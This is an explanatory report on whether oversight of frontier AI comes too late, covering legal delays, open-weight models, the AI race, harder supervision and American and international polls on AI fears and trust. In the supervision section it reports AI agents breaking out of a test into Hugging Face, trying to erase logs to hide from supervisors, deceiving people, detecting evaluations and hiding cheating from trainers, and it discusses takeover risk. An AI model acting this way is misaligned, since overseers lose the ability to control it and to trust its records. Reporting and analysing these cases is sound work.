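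Paul Christiano gave a similar warning in November. He helped invent a standard method of training chatbots on human feedback, led safety work at the US government's main AI agency, and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, though he was speaking only for himself. In *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he says that an out-of-control group of AI models could try to overthrow a government as early as 2027, and might succeed. He puts the chance of an AI takeover at about one in two if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can. He wants developers to slow down now, until they have the security and risk management to slow down further later.

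Jim VandeHei, a co-founder of the news outlet Axios, headlined his column of 12 September "It's not too late". But in the column, *Behind the Curtain* (VandeHei, 2026), he warned that the chances of the worst outcomes would "explode", probably early in 2027, if politicians and companies did nothing. He proposed an emergency effort by Congress and outside experts, a regulator able to shut models down, rules to make data centres benefit their neighbours, talks with China, and a standing group to anticipate problems. He said the plan channelled the private views of lawmakers, officials and AI laboratories, so readers cannot check how widely those people share it.

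It is much harder to find anyone who says that oversight is already too late. A professor of global media at the Chinese University of Hong Kong says so most plainly in *iMessage from Claude Mythos*, an essay in The Indian Express. The essay responds to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding security flaws, and argues that the debate over heavy or light regulation "has arrived too late". It compares regulating such a model to regulating a gun, since rules may reduce deaths but cannot return the world to how it was before guns existed.

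But the professor also hopes that international institutions could slow these technologies or refuse them. Forbidding a technology is the strongest form of oversight, so the essay is not an argument for doing nothing.

A Financial Times columnist takes a more pessimistic position, easily confused with this one, in *Why the world must agree to regulate AI* (The Irish Times, 2026), published a month before the Hugging Face attack. The columnist argues that governments should certainly try to regulate AI but will very probably fail. This prediction about politics leaves open whether a determined government could succeed.

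### Law is slower than the technology

AI models improve within months, while legislatures often take years, so a law written for one generation of models may not fit the next. The professor in The Indian Express calls this "a chasing game". Apeksha Kaushik, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, says more mildly in Shrivastava's *Speed to safety* that safeguards have not kept up with the technology. Chandrakant Agrawal, who runs a software company, says in the same article that developers' own safety testing has also fallen behind. If he is right, slowness is as much a problem for self-policing as for law.

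In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued that people can change a new technology cheaply but do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that change is slow and expensive. Scholars now call this the Collingridge dilemma. For example, city planners could easily have limited cars in 1905, but few foresaw traffic jams and smog, and by 1965 whole suburbs had grown up around the car.

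Collingridge thought control was still possible. He advised decision-makers to prefer technologies whose mistakes they could correct easily, and to keep their options open. For AI, this means asking which parts are already hard to change. A model that thousands of people have downloaded is almost impossible to withdraw. A business that has rebuilt its work around an AI service could give it up, with some disruption. But an unreleased model in a cybersecurity test has no customers, so its developer could suspend it for a week with little effect on anyone else. Most of the incidents of 2026 involved tests, and several of the models were unreleased, so in those cases the harm became visible while it was still fairly easy to correct.

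How far could the technology move while a law is on its way? One yardstick is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person. The horizon doubled roughly every seven months between 2019 and 2025, and several estimates published in 2026 put the more recent doubling time at about four months. If a law's duties begin *T* months after its introduction and the horizon doubles every *d* months, then by that date

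growth = 2^(*T*/*d*)

If the duties begin after 24 months, a horizon that doubles every four months will double six times before then, growing 64-fold. One that doubles every seven months will double about 3.4 times, growing about 11-fold. In spring 2026, METR put Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at 16 hours or more. Starting from 16 hours, the faster trend would reach 1,024 hours, about six months of full-time work, and the slower one would reach about 170 hours, or one month.

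This calculation assumes that the trend continues, which is uncertain. A shortage of chips or electricity could slow it, and the automation of AI research could speed it up. METR would also struggle to confirm that the trend was continuing, because it considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours. The measure is based largely on software tasks and requires a model to succeed only half the time. Being able to complete tasks 64 times as long does not make a model 64 times as dangerous. The calculation does show that legislators who draft rules around the abilities of today's models should expect some of those rules to be out of date when they take effect.

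The European Union's AI Act, the most ambitious AI law so far, took much longer than 24 months.

| Date | Step in the AI Act |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | The European Commission proposes the law |
| December 2023 | Parliament and member states reach a political agreement |
| August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| August 2025 | Duties begin for developers of general-purpose models |
| August 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties |

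The original proposal for the EU's AI Act came 19 months before ChatGPT and contained no specific rules for general-purpose models, so legislators had to add them during the negotiations. The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, 12 days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack. The Act also exempts most research and testing done before a model goes on the market, so it may not cover the kind of exercise in which the attack began.

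The best reply to this argument is that legislators need not write the details themselves. A statute can impose a general duty and let an expert body revise the technical standards. The AI Act, for instance, presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, but the Commission can change that figure without a new law. VandeHei wants an American body that understands the models, can shut them down and can keep pace with them.

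Delegation removes the need for a new statute each time the technology changes, but legislators must still pass the first one, and officials gain the discretion that the Cato Institute fears. However, legislators have more control over the initial delay than the EU's timetable suggests. They often give companies two years to prepare for complicated duties, but a duty to report break-ins could begin on the day the law is signed, because developers already have the logs they would need.

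### Published models cannot be recalled

The developer of an open-weight model publishes the numbers that determine how it responds. Anyone can then copy them, run the model on their own computers and retrain it to remove its safeguards. The developer cannot switch off those copies, and a court cannot order people it cannot identify to return them. *Will the AI frenzy add up to anything?*, a column in Hindustan Times, says that AI is "out of the bag globally" and that people around the world are developing it in ways the United States cannot control. It says that running an advanced Chinese model takes about $300,000 of hardware but will soon take less.

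The argument's strength depends on how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. In late September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led the Intelligence Index, a combined score from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, with 58 points. Xiaomi, a Chinese electronics company, reported 46.3 points for its MiMo-V2.6-Pro, which put it ahead of the other leading open-weight models. Epoch AI, a research group, measured the lag in months by finding when a closed model first reached an open model's score. Using its own index in October 2025, it found an average lag of about three months. That estimate is a year old, and the lag on general tests may differ from the lag on cyberattacks.

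Oversight can still help even if the lag is short. Existing open-weight models cannot be recalled, but Hinton and Christiano are worried about more capable systems, and developers decide separately whether to publish each one. A government could require tests before that decision. The lag also gives defenders time to repair software flaws before a downloadable model can exploit them. Anthropic gave selected partners early access to Mythos Preview so that they could find and repair flaws in important software, and it says the model had already identified thousands of previously unknown ones.

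The lag limits how long one country could usefully slow down alone. If open-weight models are six months behind and American companies stopped improving their own models for a year, open-weight developers working at their present pace would catch up after six months and lead for the rest of the year. Those developers might also slow down if they depend on copying the American models' output, but nobody knows by how much. A long pause would therefore need the cooperation of China, where many of the best open-weight models come from. The Hindustan Times columnist suggests that at the September summit between the two countries, the United States was still waiting for China to agree with it about the risks of open-weight models.

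### The race makes restraint impossible

Common Dreams reports that Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic, thinks AI companies are trapped in a race with each other and with foreign rivals. According to an article in Mint, critics conclude more broadly that nobody could sustain a pause, even if one is feasible in principle, because the United States and China both desperately fear falling behind.

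Niall Ferguson, a historian at the Hoover Institution in California, argues that the United States leaves the race between its AI companies unregulated largely because of its race with China, according to a column in The Irish Times. He concludes that the two governments must reach an agreement before anyone can control the companies. If he is right, domestic regulation will have to wait for that agreement, and rival governments negotiate slowly.

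The evidence does not support such a strict order. The EU passed its law without an agreement with China, although it had fewer frontier developers to lose. OpenAI halted training within days of an incident in September, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that competition makes all restraint impossible.

Within one country, a law can remove much of the problem by binding every competitor at once. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Behind the Curtain*, report that most leading AI companies would gladly slow down a little and accept "government oversight with teeth" if their rivals had to do the same. A company risks nothing by saying this in private, and Anthropic's draft bill would give the government much weaker power than VandeHei proposes.

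No court can enforce a bargain between countries, so each side has to be able to check on the other. The hardware that AI needs makes this easier. Nvidia designs most of the chips for frontier training, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print their finest patterns. The largest training runs take place in data centres that can use as much electricity as a city. Inspectors could count chips and visit sites of that size far more easily than they could search the world for software.

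This bottleneck applies mainly to training the largest models. Running a finished model takes far less hardware, and the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls as methods improve. A treaty that limited only today's largest data centres would gradually become less effective. There is also no agreed system yet for inspecting these centres.

VandeHei suggests a framework like the one that has governed nuclear weapons, and asks whether an authoritarian government would want an AI that nobody, including itself, could control. Such a system would threaten the Chinese leadership too, but nuclear controls came slowly. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, and the superpowers did not agree on a partial ban on nuclear tests until 1963. If Hinton's estimate is right, governments have less than 14 years to agree on controls for AI.

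### Models are becoming harder to supervise

Overseers learn about a model by testing it and reading records of what it has done. Both methods work less well if the model hides what it is doing or behaves differently when it detects a test. Shrivastava reports that Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs a United Nations scientific panel on AI, says tests have already shown frontier models deceiving people, and that some models can detect when they are being evaluated.

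Christiano thinks current training methods can make this worse. Developers reward models for high scores, and models sometimes get those scores by cheating. Trainers can penalise only the cheating they notice. Suppose a model cheats in 10 of 100 exercises and the trainers catch eight. If training eliminates those eight kinds of cheating and leaves the other two, the trainers will see no cheating, even though the model still cheats in two exercises. It may also have learned to cheat in more ways that they miss.

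Developers are using AI models for more and more of the work of building new models. Coxon told CNN that the danger could grow sharply in 2027 or 2028, once AI systems can carry out AI research themselves. He later told Fox News that some people in the field thought this could happen within six months. Croxton (2026) reports in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that experts think superintelligent AI could arrive as soon as 2027. If AI capabilities grow at an accelerating rate while supervision weakens, overseers could fall permanently behind.

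Some employees believe their companies are close to that point. *AI employees sound alarm* (Allen, 2026) summarises interviews by the Axios reporter Madison Mills with more than two dozen sources. Mills found that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies can safely release their strongest internal models. One researcher said that models smarter than people would be able to trick them, and that many existing safety methods would then stop working. Others thought the problem could be fixed, while some wanted companies to stop training new models entirely.

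These employees have direct knowledge that outsiders lack. But Allen does not name them, and worried employees may be more willing than contented ones to speak to a reporter. The companies also had not released the models, which counts slightly against the view that oversight comes too late. The companies could still contain the danger the employees described, if containment worked better than it had in July.

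The evidence from July is mixed. NDTV Profit reports that the agents tried to erase records of their actions to hide them from human supervisors, though Greenblatt thought such deception was rare. Outside investigators could still reconstruct much of the attack from the records, but only after it was over and with the help of other AI agents. OpenAI failed to act on its own warning signs from May because of weak internal reporting, which it could improve without better technology for monitoring models.

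Christiano considers the attack close to what an AI takeover would look like. In his view, the main differences were that the agents did not see humans as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely. Those are large differences, and the central question is whether more capable models would develop that view of humans and that ambition. Christiano does not claim to know that they would.

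Automated research does not necessarily lead to a runaway process either. AI that designs better AI still needs chips and electricity to run its experiments. The Hindustan Times columnist names both as obstacles to superintelligence and adds that models lack practical knowledge of the physical world. For example, OpenAI's Astra model produced a drawing of a jet engine for one user, but it would need a lot of human help to equip a factory and build the engine. This is a better argument against a sudden transformation of industry than against a dangerous cyberattack, which does not require a factory.

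If supervision is getting harder each month, that is a reason to begin sooner. Inspectors who start while models are still fairly easy to interpret can learn how the models behave and set conditions for the next generation. The growing difficulty would be a reason to give up only if it were already too late for oversight to work, and neither Hinton nor Christiano claims that.

### The industry is too rich to restrain

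The last argument is that AI companies can spend heavily on elections, and that a government that depends on AI for economic growth may be afraid to restrain them. The professor in The Indian Express cites valuations of $380 billion for Anthropic and $852 billion for OpenAI as a sign that companies have turned society's dependence on them into private power. Common Dreams says President Trump opposes regulation because he is concerned about the stock market, but that is a critic's guess at his motives.

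Leading the Future, a super PAC funded by the AI industry, is the clearest example of the industry's political spending. Super PACs are political committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. The New Republic's *What Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon Have in Common* reports that the group spent millions to defeat Alex Bores, who had championed AI regulation in New York's state legislature and ran for Congress in 2026. Bores lost. One race isn't enough to tell how much the money contributed, but other politicians may still take his loss as a warning.

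At a conference in September, Sanders told AI executives to stop putting hundreds of millions of dollars into super PACs. He plainly believes the industry has too much power, but he was about to propose a ban on superintelligence, so he does not believe the industry is unbeatable.

The industry's conduct suggests that it expects some regulation. Leading the Future wants fairly loose federal rules. In August it praised Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan for working across party lines on a bill that would require large developers to accept independent evaluation and report serious safety incidents, though it has not endorsed the bill. Obernolte said that OpenAI's head of global affairs had asked him how he could help. VandeHei describes executives as frightened by a public backlash and ready to share the financial benefits of data centres with local people. If the industry were confident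 that it could prevent every law, it would have less reason to bargain. The more likely danger is that it will use its money to get a weak law passed.

Banks were rich in 2008, and the economy depended on them even more obviously than it depends on AI today. Their importance was a large part of the case for regulating them, but Congress passed a major banking law only in 2010, after a financial crisis. Greg Jensen, the chief investment officer of the hedge fund Bridgewater Associates, told Bloomberg that governments would probably do nothing about AI until it started killing people, and that it would be much better to begin before then, Common Dreams reports.

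### How the belief can make itself true

Jensen's prediction and the Financial Times columnist's expectation of failure concern what people will do, so whether people believe them can affect the result. Suppose that ten senators would each support a difficult AI bill only if they expected at least six of the others to support it. All ten vote for it if they expect that much support. If news reports convince them that the cause is lost, none does, and the prediction comes true even though their opinions of the bill are the same in both cases.

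Believing that oversight comes too late can help make it true. This effect is strongest for the arguments about the AI race and the industry's wealth, because both depend on each participant's guess about whether others will act. It does not apply to claims about the technology, since people cannot recall a downloaded model or make a deceptive one easier to interpret by being more optimistic.

A person can also think that oversight will probably fail and still support it. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 20%, and that oversight would halve it if there is still time. Someone who thinks there is a 70% chance that it is already too late should expect oversight to reduce the risk by 3 percentage points (0.3 × 10). Whether that is worthwhile depends on how bad the catastrophe would be and what the rules would prevent people from doing. With a catastrophe on the scale that Hinton fears, 3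 points would justify a great deal of inconvenience. The Irish Times' *‘I told you so’ will be too late* (2026) makes a similar argument for slowing AI down, which it describes as practically and politically hard, but right.

Putting a date on a warning is risky. If autumn 2027 arrives without a disaster, many people will conclude that Hinton was wrong, although a danger can be real even if the timing is mistaken. The opposite error is to wait until nobody can dispute the danger. In late November, VandeHei and Allen still thought there was time to prevent the worst, but they warned that it would be too late once someone had attacked the electricity grid or released a pathogen in a school. They expected that politicians would then act quickly and in a panic.

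## What people fear from frontier AI

Hinton and Christiano fear a permanent loss of control over AI. Many Americans share some of that fear, but the figures in polls from September and October 2026 varied widely depending on how the question was asked. In one poll, 73% were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, while 33% saw a high risk of human extinction in another about two weeks later.

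### Four American polls

The higher figure comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), in which 38% of adults were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Another 14% were not so concerned, and 11% were not concerned at all. When asked which worried them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing the harm.

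A poll by CBS News and the polling firm YouGov found that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, and even more worry that people will use the models to harm others (CBS News, *Will AI harm humans?*, 2026).

In a poll by AP-NORC, a centre run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC at the University of Chicago, 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). Pew Research Center found a similar share, 63%, in a February survey (*Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026), although Pew also offered "not sure" as an answer, which 16% chose. About eight in 10 adults in the AP-NORC poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

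The lower extinction figure comes from an Ipsos poll for ABC News and the Washington Post. Ipsos asked people to rate the risk of several possible consequences of AI's growth, and The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* gives the share who called each one a high risk.

| Poll | Field dates (2026) | Sample | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBS News/YouGov | 16–18 September | 2,051 adults, ±2.5 points | Online panel of volunteers |
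| AP-NORC, reported by Labow | 24–28 September | 2,140 adults, ±2.9 points | Randomly recruited panel, online and by telephone |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Published 30 September | US adults | Usually random telephone calls by live interviewers |
| ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos, reported by The Pulse of NH | 9–13 October | 2,545 adults, ±2 points (±2.8 for questions put to half the sample) | Randomly recruited panel, online |

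AP-NORC's margin of error is wider than the 2.1 points for a simple random sample of that size because it accounts for weighting and panel design. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) reached 963 registered voters in July, with a margin of 4.1 points. Even with a sample that small, the margin on the 19-point gap between misuse and autonomous agents would be only about 7 points, so sampling error does not explain the gap.

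### Why 73% and 33% do not conflict

People's concern about an outcome depends on how bad it would be as well as how likely it is. Homeowners buy fire insurance although few expect a fire this year. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% could consistently tell Quinnipiac that they are very concerned and tell Ipsos that the risk is not high.

Quinnipiac's wording was also easier to agree with than a question about extinction itself, which is what Ipsos asked. AI could threaten human survival without ending it, and "could potentially" covers even remote possibilities.

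The response scales also differ. Quinnipiac's 73% combines the top two of four answers, and the 38% who were very concerned are much closer to the 33% in the Ipsos poll. iDNES.cz's *Dvě třetiny Američanů odmítají nová datová centra*, a Czech news report that draws on the Washington Post, describes the Ipsos answers as "high or very high" risk, so the 33% may also combine two answers. A person who considered extinction a moderate risk would not count towards the 33% but could easily be among Quinnipiac's 73%.

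The research firm Public First polled 2,064 adults online for Politico on 13–15 September. Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate risk. The share who fear this outcome is therefore 17%, 37% or 63%, depending on which of these answers are counted. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* leads with 63%, but warns against treating majority opinion as a guide to the actual danger.

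Also, some people who call extinction likely probably don't mean it as a forecast. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports on a survey of 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June, before the summer's disclosures. In the survey, 27% said that humanity would probably go extinct because of AI, and 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. Exactly a quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but left AI off their list. About 2% did both, or roughly one in 14 of those who expected extinction, which is hardly more than the 6% among all voters. Some of those who left AI off their list may expect the disaster to be far off, or think that politicians can't prevent it. Others may have been expressing general unease about AI.

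Two more results from the autumn are also 73% and are easy to confuse with Quinnipiac's. In one, 73% told Ipsos there was a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems. The other is from a separate Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults, conducted online over four days to 20 September. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that 73% worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society. That worry is about the companies, and people could share it while thinking mainly of lost jobs.

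### Where loss of control ranks

In the ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll, extinction came last of five risks.

| Share who see a high risk of | All adults | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI hacking secure computer systems | 73% | Over 50% | Over 50% | Over 50% |
| The elimination of many jobs | 65% | Over 50% | Over 50% | Over 50% |
| People losing the ability to decide without AI | 62% | 68% | 63% | 55% |
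| Greater economic inequality | 54% | 66% | 57% | 36% |
| Human extinction | 33% | 40% | 34% | 24% |

But extinction is only the worst possible result of losing control of AI. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, they were both hacking a secure system and escaping their developer's control. A criminal who tells an agent to steal passwords is also using AI to hack, but the agent is still under control. Someone who calls AI hacking a high risk could be thinking of either or both kinds, so the poll cannot show how many people fear agents acting on their own.

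Loss of control ranks much higher among the government priorities that AP-NORC asked about. Similar shares of people called human control and protecting workers highly important, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. About half said the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer said it of competing with China. A person can want the government to prevent something without expecting it to happen.

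In both Quinnipiac's and CBS's polls, more Americans worry about people misusing AI than about autonomous agents. Quinnipiac, unlike CBS, made respondents choose between the two, so someone who greatly feared both counted for only one. CBS found majorities worried about each. Quinnipiac's 33% for autonomous agents therefore doesn't mean that the other two-thirds of Americans are relaxed about them.

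The two dangers are also hard to separate. OpenAI's staff switched off their models' usual filters before the July attack, and the agents then did things nobody had told them to do. A respondent who blamed the company might count that as harm by humans, and another might count it as harm by agents.

Fear of losing jobs is widespread in every poll that asks about it. In March, Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that 70% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. In Axios' *Youth poll* (2026), 27% of those aged 18 to 34 believed that an employer had already replaced them or someone they knew with AI. Axios notes that research suggests a smaller share have actually lost jobs this way. A single redundancy could also produce dozens of these answers, because many people may know the person who lost the job.

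Privacy was not among the five risks in the October poll, so it is unclear how it would rank. The Los Angeles Times quotes Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah who uses AI to create assignments, as saying that children, teenagers and privacy all need protection.

Fewer people seem to worry about AI's effects on the environment than about hacking or jobs, although pollsters asked about the environment differently. In a September poll by AP-NORC and the University of Chicago's energy institute, 53% were extremely or very concerned about AI's environmental effects, according to Boston 25 News' *There's one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms*. About three in 10 were as concerned about the effects of air travel or meat production.

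Nearly twice as many people see a high risk of becoming dependent on AI as see a high risk of AI causing human extinction. Kelly Opp, a 62-year-old Republican in New Mexico, told the Associated Press that AI could make people lazy because they would no longer have to research things themselves, but she was not bothered by its speed. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, said his main worry was losing his job, then brought up the film *Terminator*, in which machines turn on people. Many people have several fears at once, which surveys that rank fears can obscure.

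### Who worries most

Democrats worry more than Republicans about most of these dangers. The gap is 30 points for inequality, 16 for extinction and 13 for dependence. About two-thirds of Democrats and four in 10 Republicans are highly concerned about AI's effect on the environment. Labow reports that similar shares of both parties consider keeping AI under human control an important priority. The gaps seem widest where AI touches on an older political argument, such as the one over inequality.

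In the Politico poll, which classified people by their vote in the 2024 presidential election, 17% on both the left and the right thought that AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. Blaze Media, a conservative outlet, emphasises how close the two sides were, but the gap widens when the top three answers are combined, with 72% on the left and 61% on the right seeing at least a moderate risk.

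Younger adults are more worried than older ones, even though they use AI more. In the October poll, 65% of those under 30 called AI bad for society, compared with 53% of those aged 40 and over. Adults under 50 were also more likely than average to see a high risk of dependence (67%). AP-NORC asked whether AI was developing too fast, and *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026) gives the share who said it was as 70% of those under 30 and 60% of those aged 60 and over. Pointer describes these people as wanting AI slowed, but someone could think AI is developing too fast and still oppose a slowdown for fear of China.

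CBS found little difference by age or party. It found that people who expected AI to take jobs were the most pessimistic about AI in general. This could explain some of the gap between young and old in other polls, since young people have more working years ahead of them. Alternatively, people who already dislike AI may expect the worst of it in every respect, including jobs.

Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* gives some evidence of how men's and women's views differed on 12–15 December 2025, well before the incidents. Women were more likely than men to prefer careful development, and mothers were more likely than fathers to prefer it. However, men and women were equally likely to expect AI to widen the income gap.

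Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports that 72% of American adults have used at least one major AI tool and 27% use AI every day. Fewer than one in 10 would let it make the final decision on matters such as hiring, loans or parole without human supervision. Similarly, 50% of respondents in the October poll said that AI is good for them personally, but only 42% said that it is good for society.

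### The public and AI experts

AI experts expect far more good from AI than the public does. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) compares the two groups using surveys by the Pew Research Center. Pew surveyed 1,013 experts between August and October 2024, all authors or presenters at recent AI conferences. It surveyed 5,410 randomly recruited adults on 12–18 August 2024, with a margin of error of 1.6 percentage points (Pew Research Center, *Methodology*, 2025). The response rate for the public survey was 3%, counting everyone who had declined to join the panel or had left it.

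| View of AI over the next 20 years | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Positive effect on medical care | 84% | 44% |
| Positive effect on how people do their jobs | 73% | 23% |
| Positive effect on the economy | 69% | 21% |
| Positive effect on elections | 11% | 9% |
| Fewer jobs | 39% | 64% |

Experts know more about AI, but they also have careers in it, and the survey can't show how much of their optimism comes from knowledge and how much from self-interest. Even so, hardly any expect AI to improve elections, and they see more danger than the public does for truck drivers such as Theusch.

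The Forecasting Research Institute, which collects predictions from experts and ordinary people, found that the public usually expected slower AI progress than experts, so overestimating the pace of progress doesn't explain the public's pessimism. The median expert predicted that generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, would assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, compared with the public's 10%. (Stanford HAI's list of highlights gives the experts' figure as 80%, which contradicts its own text and is presumably a mistake.) People can expect relatively slow progress and still think it is too fast for society to cope with.

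Experts and the public agree more closely about some of AI's effects on the mind. Elon University in North Carolina surveyed 1,005 adults in July 2025 and compared their answers with those of experts. It found that 55% of the public and 53% of the experts expected AI to do more harm than good to mental well-being by 2035. For decision-making and problem-solving, the figures were 48% and 30%, so the public fears dependence on AI more than the experts do.

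Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Depending on how the question was worded, between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. Evan Hubinger, a scientist at Anthropic, put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade, The Straits Times reports. A researcher who gives such an estimate would probably answer "very concerned" in Quinnipiac's poll. It is less clear whether they would call a 10% chance a "high risk" in Ipsos's poll, because Ipsos let respondents decide what "high" means.

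### Outside the United States

Americans are more pessimistic about AI than people in most countries. Ipsos surveyed 23,216 adults in 30 countries between 21 March and 4 April 2025. Stanford HAI reports that 52% said products and services using AI made them nervous, while 59% said these products had more benefits than drawbacks. North Americans and Europeans tended to be more nervous and less excited than others. People in China and Indonesia were the most excited, and fewer than half of them were nervous.

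Opinion also differs widely on jobs. In the United States, 67% of respondents expected AI to eliminate jobs, as did 68% in Canada. More than 60% in Nigeria, Japan, Mexico, South Korea, India and the United Arab Emirates expected it to create more jobs than it eliminated. Only 33% of Americans thought AI would improve their own job, compared with a global average of 40%.

Nervousness about AI products is much milder than fear of losing control of AI. People might be nervous because a chatbot gives bad medical advice or a bank uses AI to judge loan applications. In India, the share of people who were nervous rose by 14 percentage points in a year while excitement barely changed, so a country's enthusiasm for AI can't be taken for granted.

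Online surveys may also distort comparisons between rich and poor countries. Stanford HAI warns that the Nigerian respondents in a University of Melbourne online survey were more urban and better educated than Nigerians in general. If other online surveys have the same problem, they make people in poorer countries look more familiar with AI, and perhaps more comfortable with it, than they are.

Ipsos finished its interviews 15 months before the attack on Hugging Face, so its results are useful mainly as a baseline for later polls.

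## Whom the public trusts to keep AI safe

Most Americans have little confidence in AI developers or the government to keep AI safe, and they felt this way before the disclosures of July 2026. Even so, most of them want the government to regulate AI.

### Trust and trustworthiness

In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (1995), the management scholars Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions. The person who trusts expects the other party to do something important, whether or not anyone can monitor or control that party. A patient under anaesthetic trusts a surgeon in this sense. A customer who pays a builder only after an inspection needs much less trust.

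Trustworthiness is a quality of the surgeon or the builder. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman give three grounds for it:

- Ability is skill at the particular task.
- Benevolence, or goodwill, is wanting to do right by the person who trusts, and not only to make a profit.
- Integrity is honesty, along with keeping to principles that the person accepts.

People can trust a company more or less than it deserves. *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) tracks trust in AI brands using surveys by the polling firm Morning Consult. In the year to April 2026, Google's Gemini was the only leading brand to gain much trust in the United States, rising six points. The Gemini break-ins happened a month later, without the public's knowledge.

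An incident can damage one ground for trust without affecting the others. When agents escape from a closed test, the developer has shown that it lacks the ability to contain them, even if it is good at building models. Late disclosure, such as Google's, damages trust in a company's integrity. Trust in a company's goodwill suffers if people believe that it knowingly put others at risk to stay ahead of its rivals. Some readers may have concluded this about OpenAI from the report that its executives had dismissed internal safety warnings. A single announcement can also weaken one ground and strengthen another. Anthropic's review of its own test runs exposed poor containment, but it also showed that the company was willing to admit it.

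Trust in a developer's integrity is probably harder to restore than trust in its ability. A developer can fix a faulty test environment, but outsiders usually learn of the fix from the developer, and they have less reason to believe a company that kept quiet about an earlier problem.

Polls from the spring of 2026 suggest that many Americans already doubted the companies' goodwill and integrity. On 6 May, Morning Consult showed 16 favourable statements about American AI companies to 1,048 adults. Laughlin reports that 24% agreed that the companies were innovative. Only 13% agreed with each of the statements that they were upfront about risks, that they responded quickly when their products caused harm, and that they sincerely wanted to limit that harm. The fewest, 12%, agreed that the companies' leaders were generally credible and trustworthy. The order of the statements is more informative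 than the percentages, because few people agreed with any of them and only 28% agreed with an unfavourable statement that untrustworthy people run these companies.

The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less* reports that 5% of respondents to a Quinnipiac poll in March thought AI development was led by organisations that represented their interests, while 47% thought it was led by organisations that did not. In the same poll, 76% thought businesses were not open enough about how they use AI, according to HotHardware's *Majority Of Americans Say AI Does More Harm Than Good, Poll Finds*. In May, CBS News (2026) asked why AI companies encourage people to use AI. Large majorities thought the companies wanted to gain power for themselves and to replace human workers. Smaller majorities thought they wanted to advance science and medicine, so many people see both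 good and bad motives in the same companies.

### Trust in the developers

The best survey of trust in developers before the disclosures is by Pew, which recruits its panel at random. Pew interviewed 5,119 adults on 17–23 February, five months before the Hugging Face attack, and 59% had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, *Americans and AI 2026*, 2026).

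The overall figure was also 59% in 2024, but the parties have since moved apart. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) shows that the share of Republicans with little or no confidence in the companies fell from 60% to 53%, while the share among Democrats rose from 59% to 65%.

Gallup and Bentley University ask more broadly whether people trust "businesses" to use AI responsibly, so a respondent might be thinking of a bank or a supermarket. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 27% trusted businesses a lot or some, down from 31% in 2025 after two years of slow gains, but still above the levels of 2023 and 2024. Among adults under 30, trust fell from 30% to 20%, and the share with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41%.

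Unwire.hk had quoted those figures by 16 August in *美國年輕人集體不信任 AI 巨頭 Alex Karp不信任率高達 81% 居首* (2026), so Gallup must have finished its interviews within a month of the first Hugging Face announcement, and may well have finished before the announcement.

In Morning Consult's May survey, each group's score was the share of people who trusted it to use AI responsibly minus the share who distrusted it. AI companies scored −14 overall, slightly better than large technology companies in general, at −18. Among people earning at least $100,000 a year, AI companies scored +11, compared with −22 among those earning less than $50,000. Wealthier people may have gained more from AI so far or feel less threatened by it.

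Another survey that month asked registered voters which of eight technology companies they trusted most to develop AI responsibly. According to Veleonis' *America's AI Leaders Built the Case for Scale Before Earning Public Trust* (2026), 59% chose none of them or were unsure, and Google came first with 10%. Veleonis is a consultancy that advises clients on public opinion, so it benefits from finding that the industry has a trust problem, but its result is in line with Pew's.

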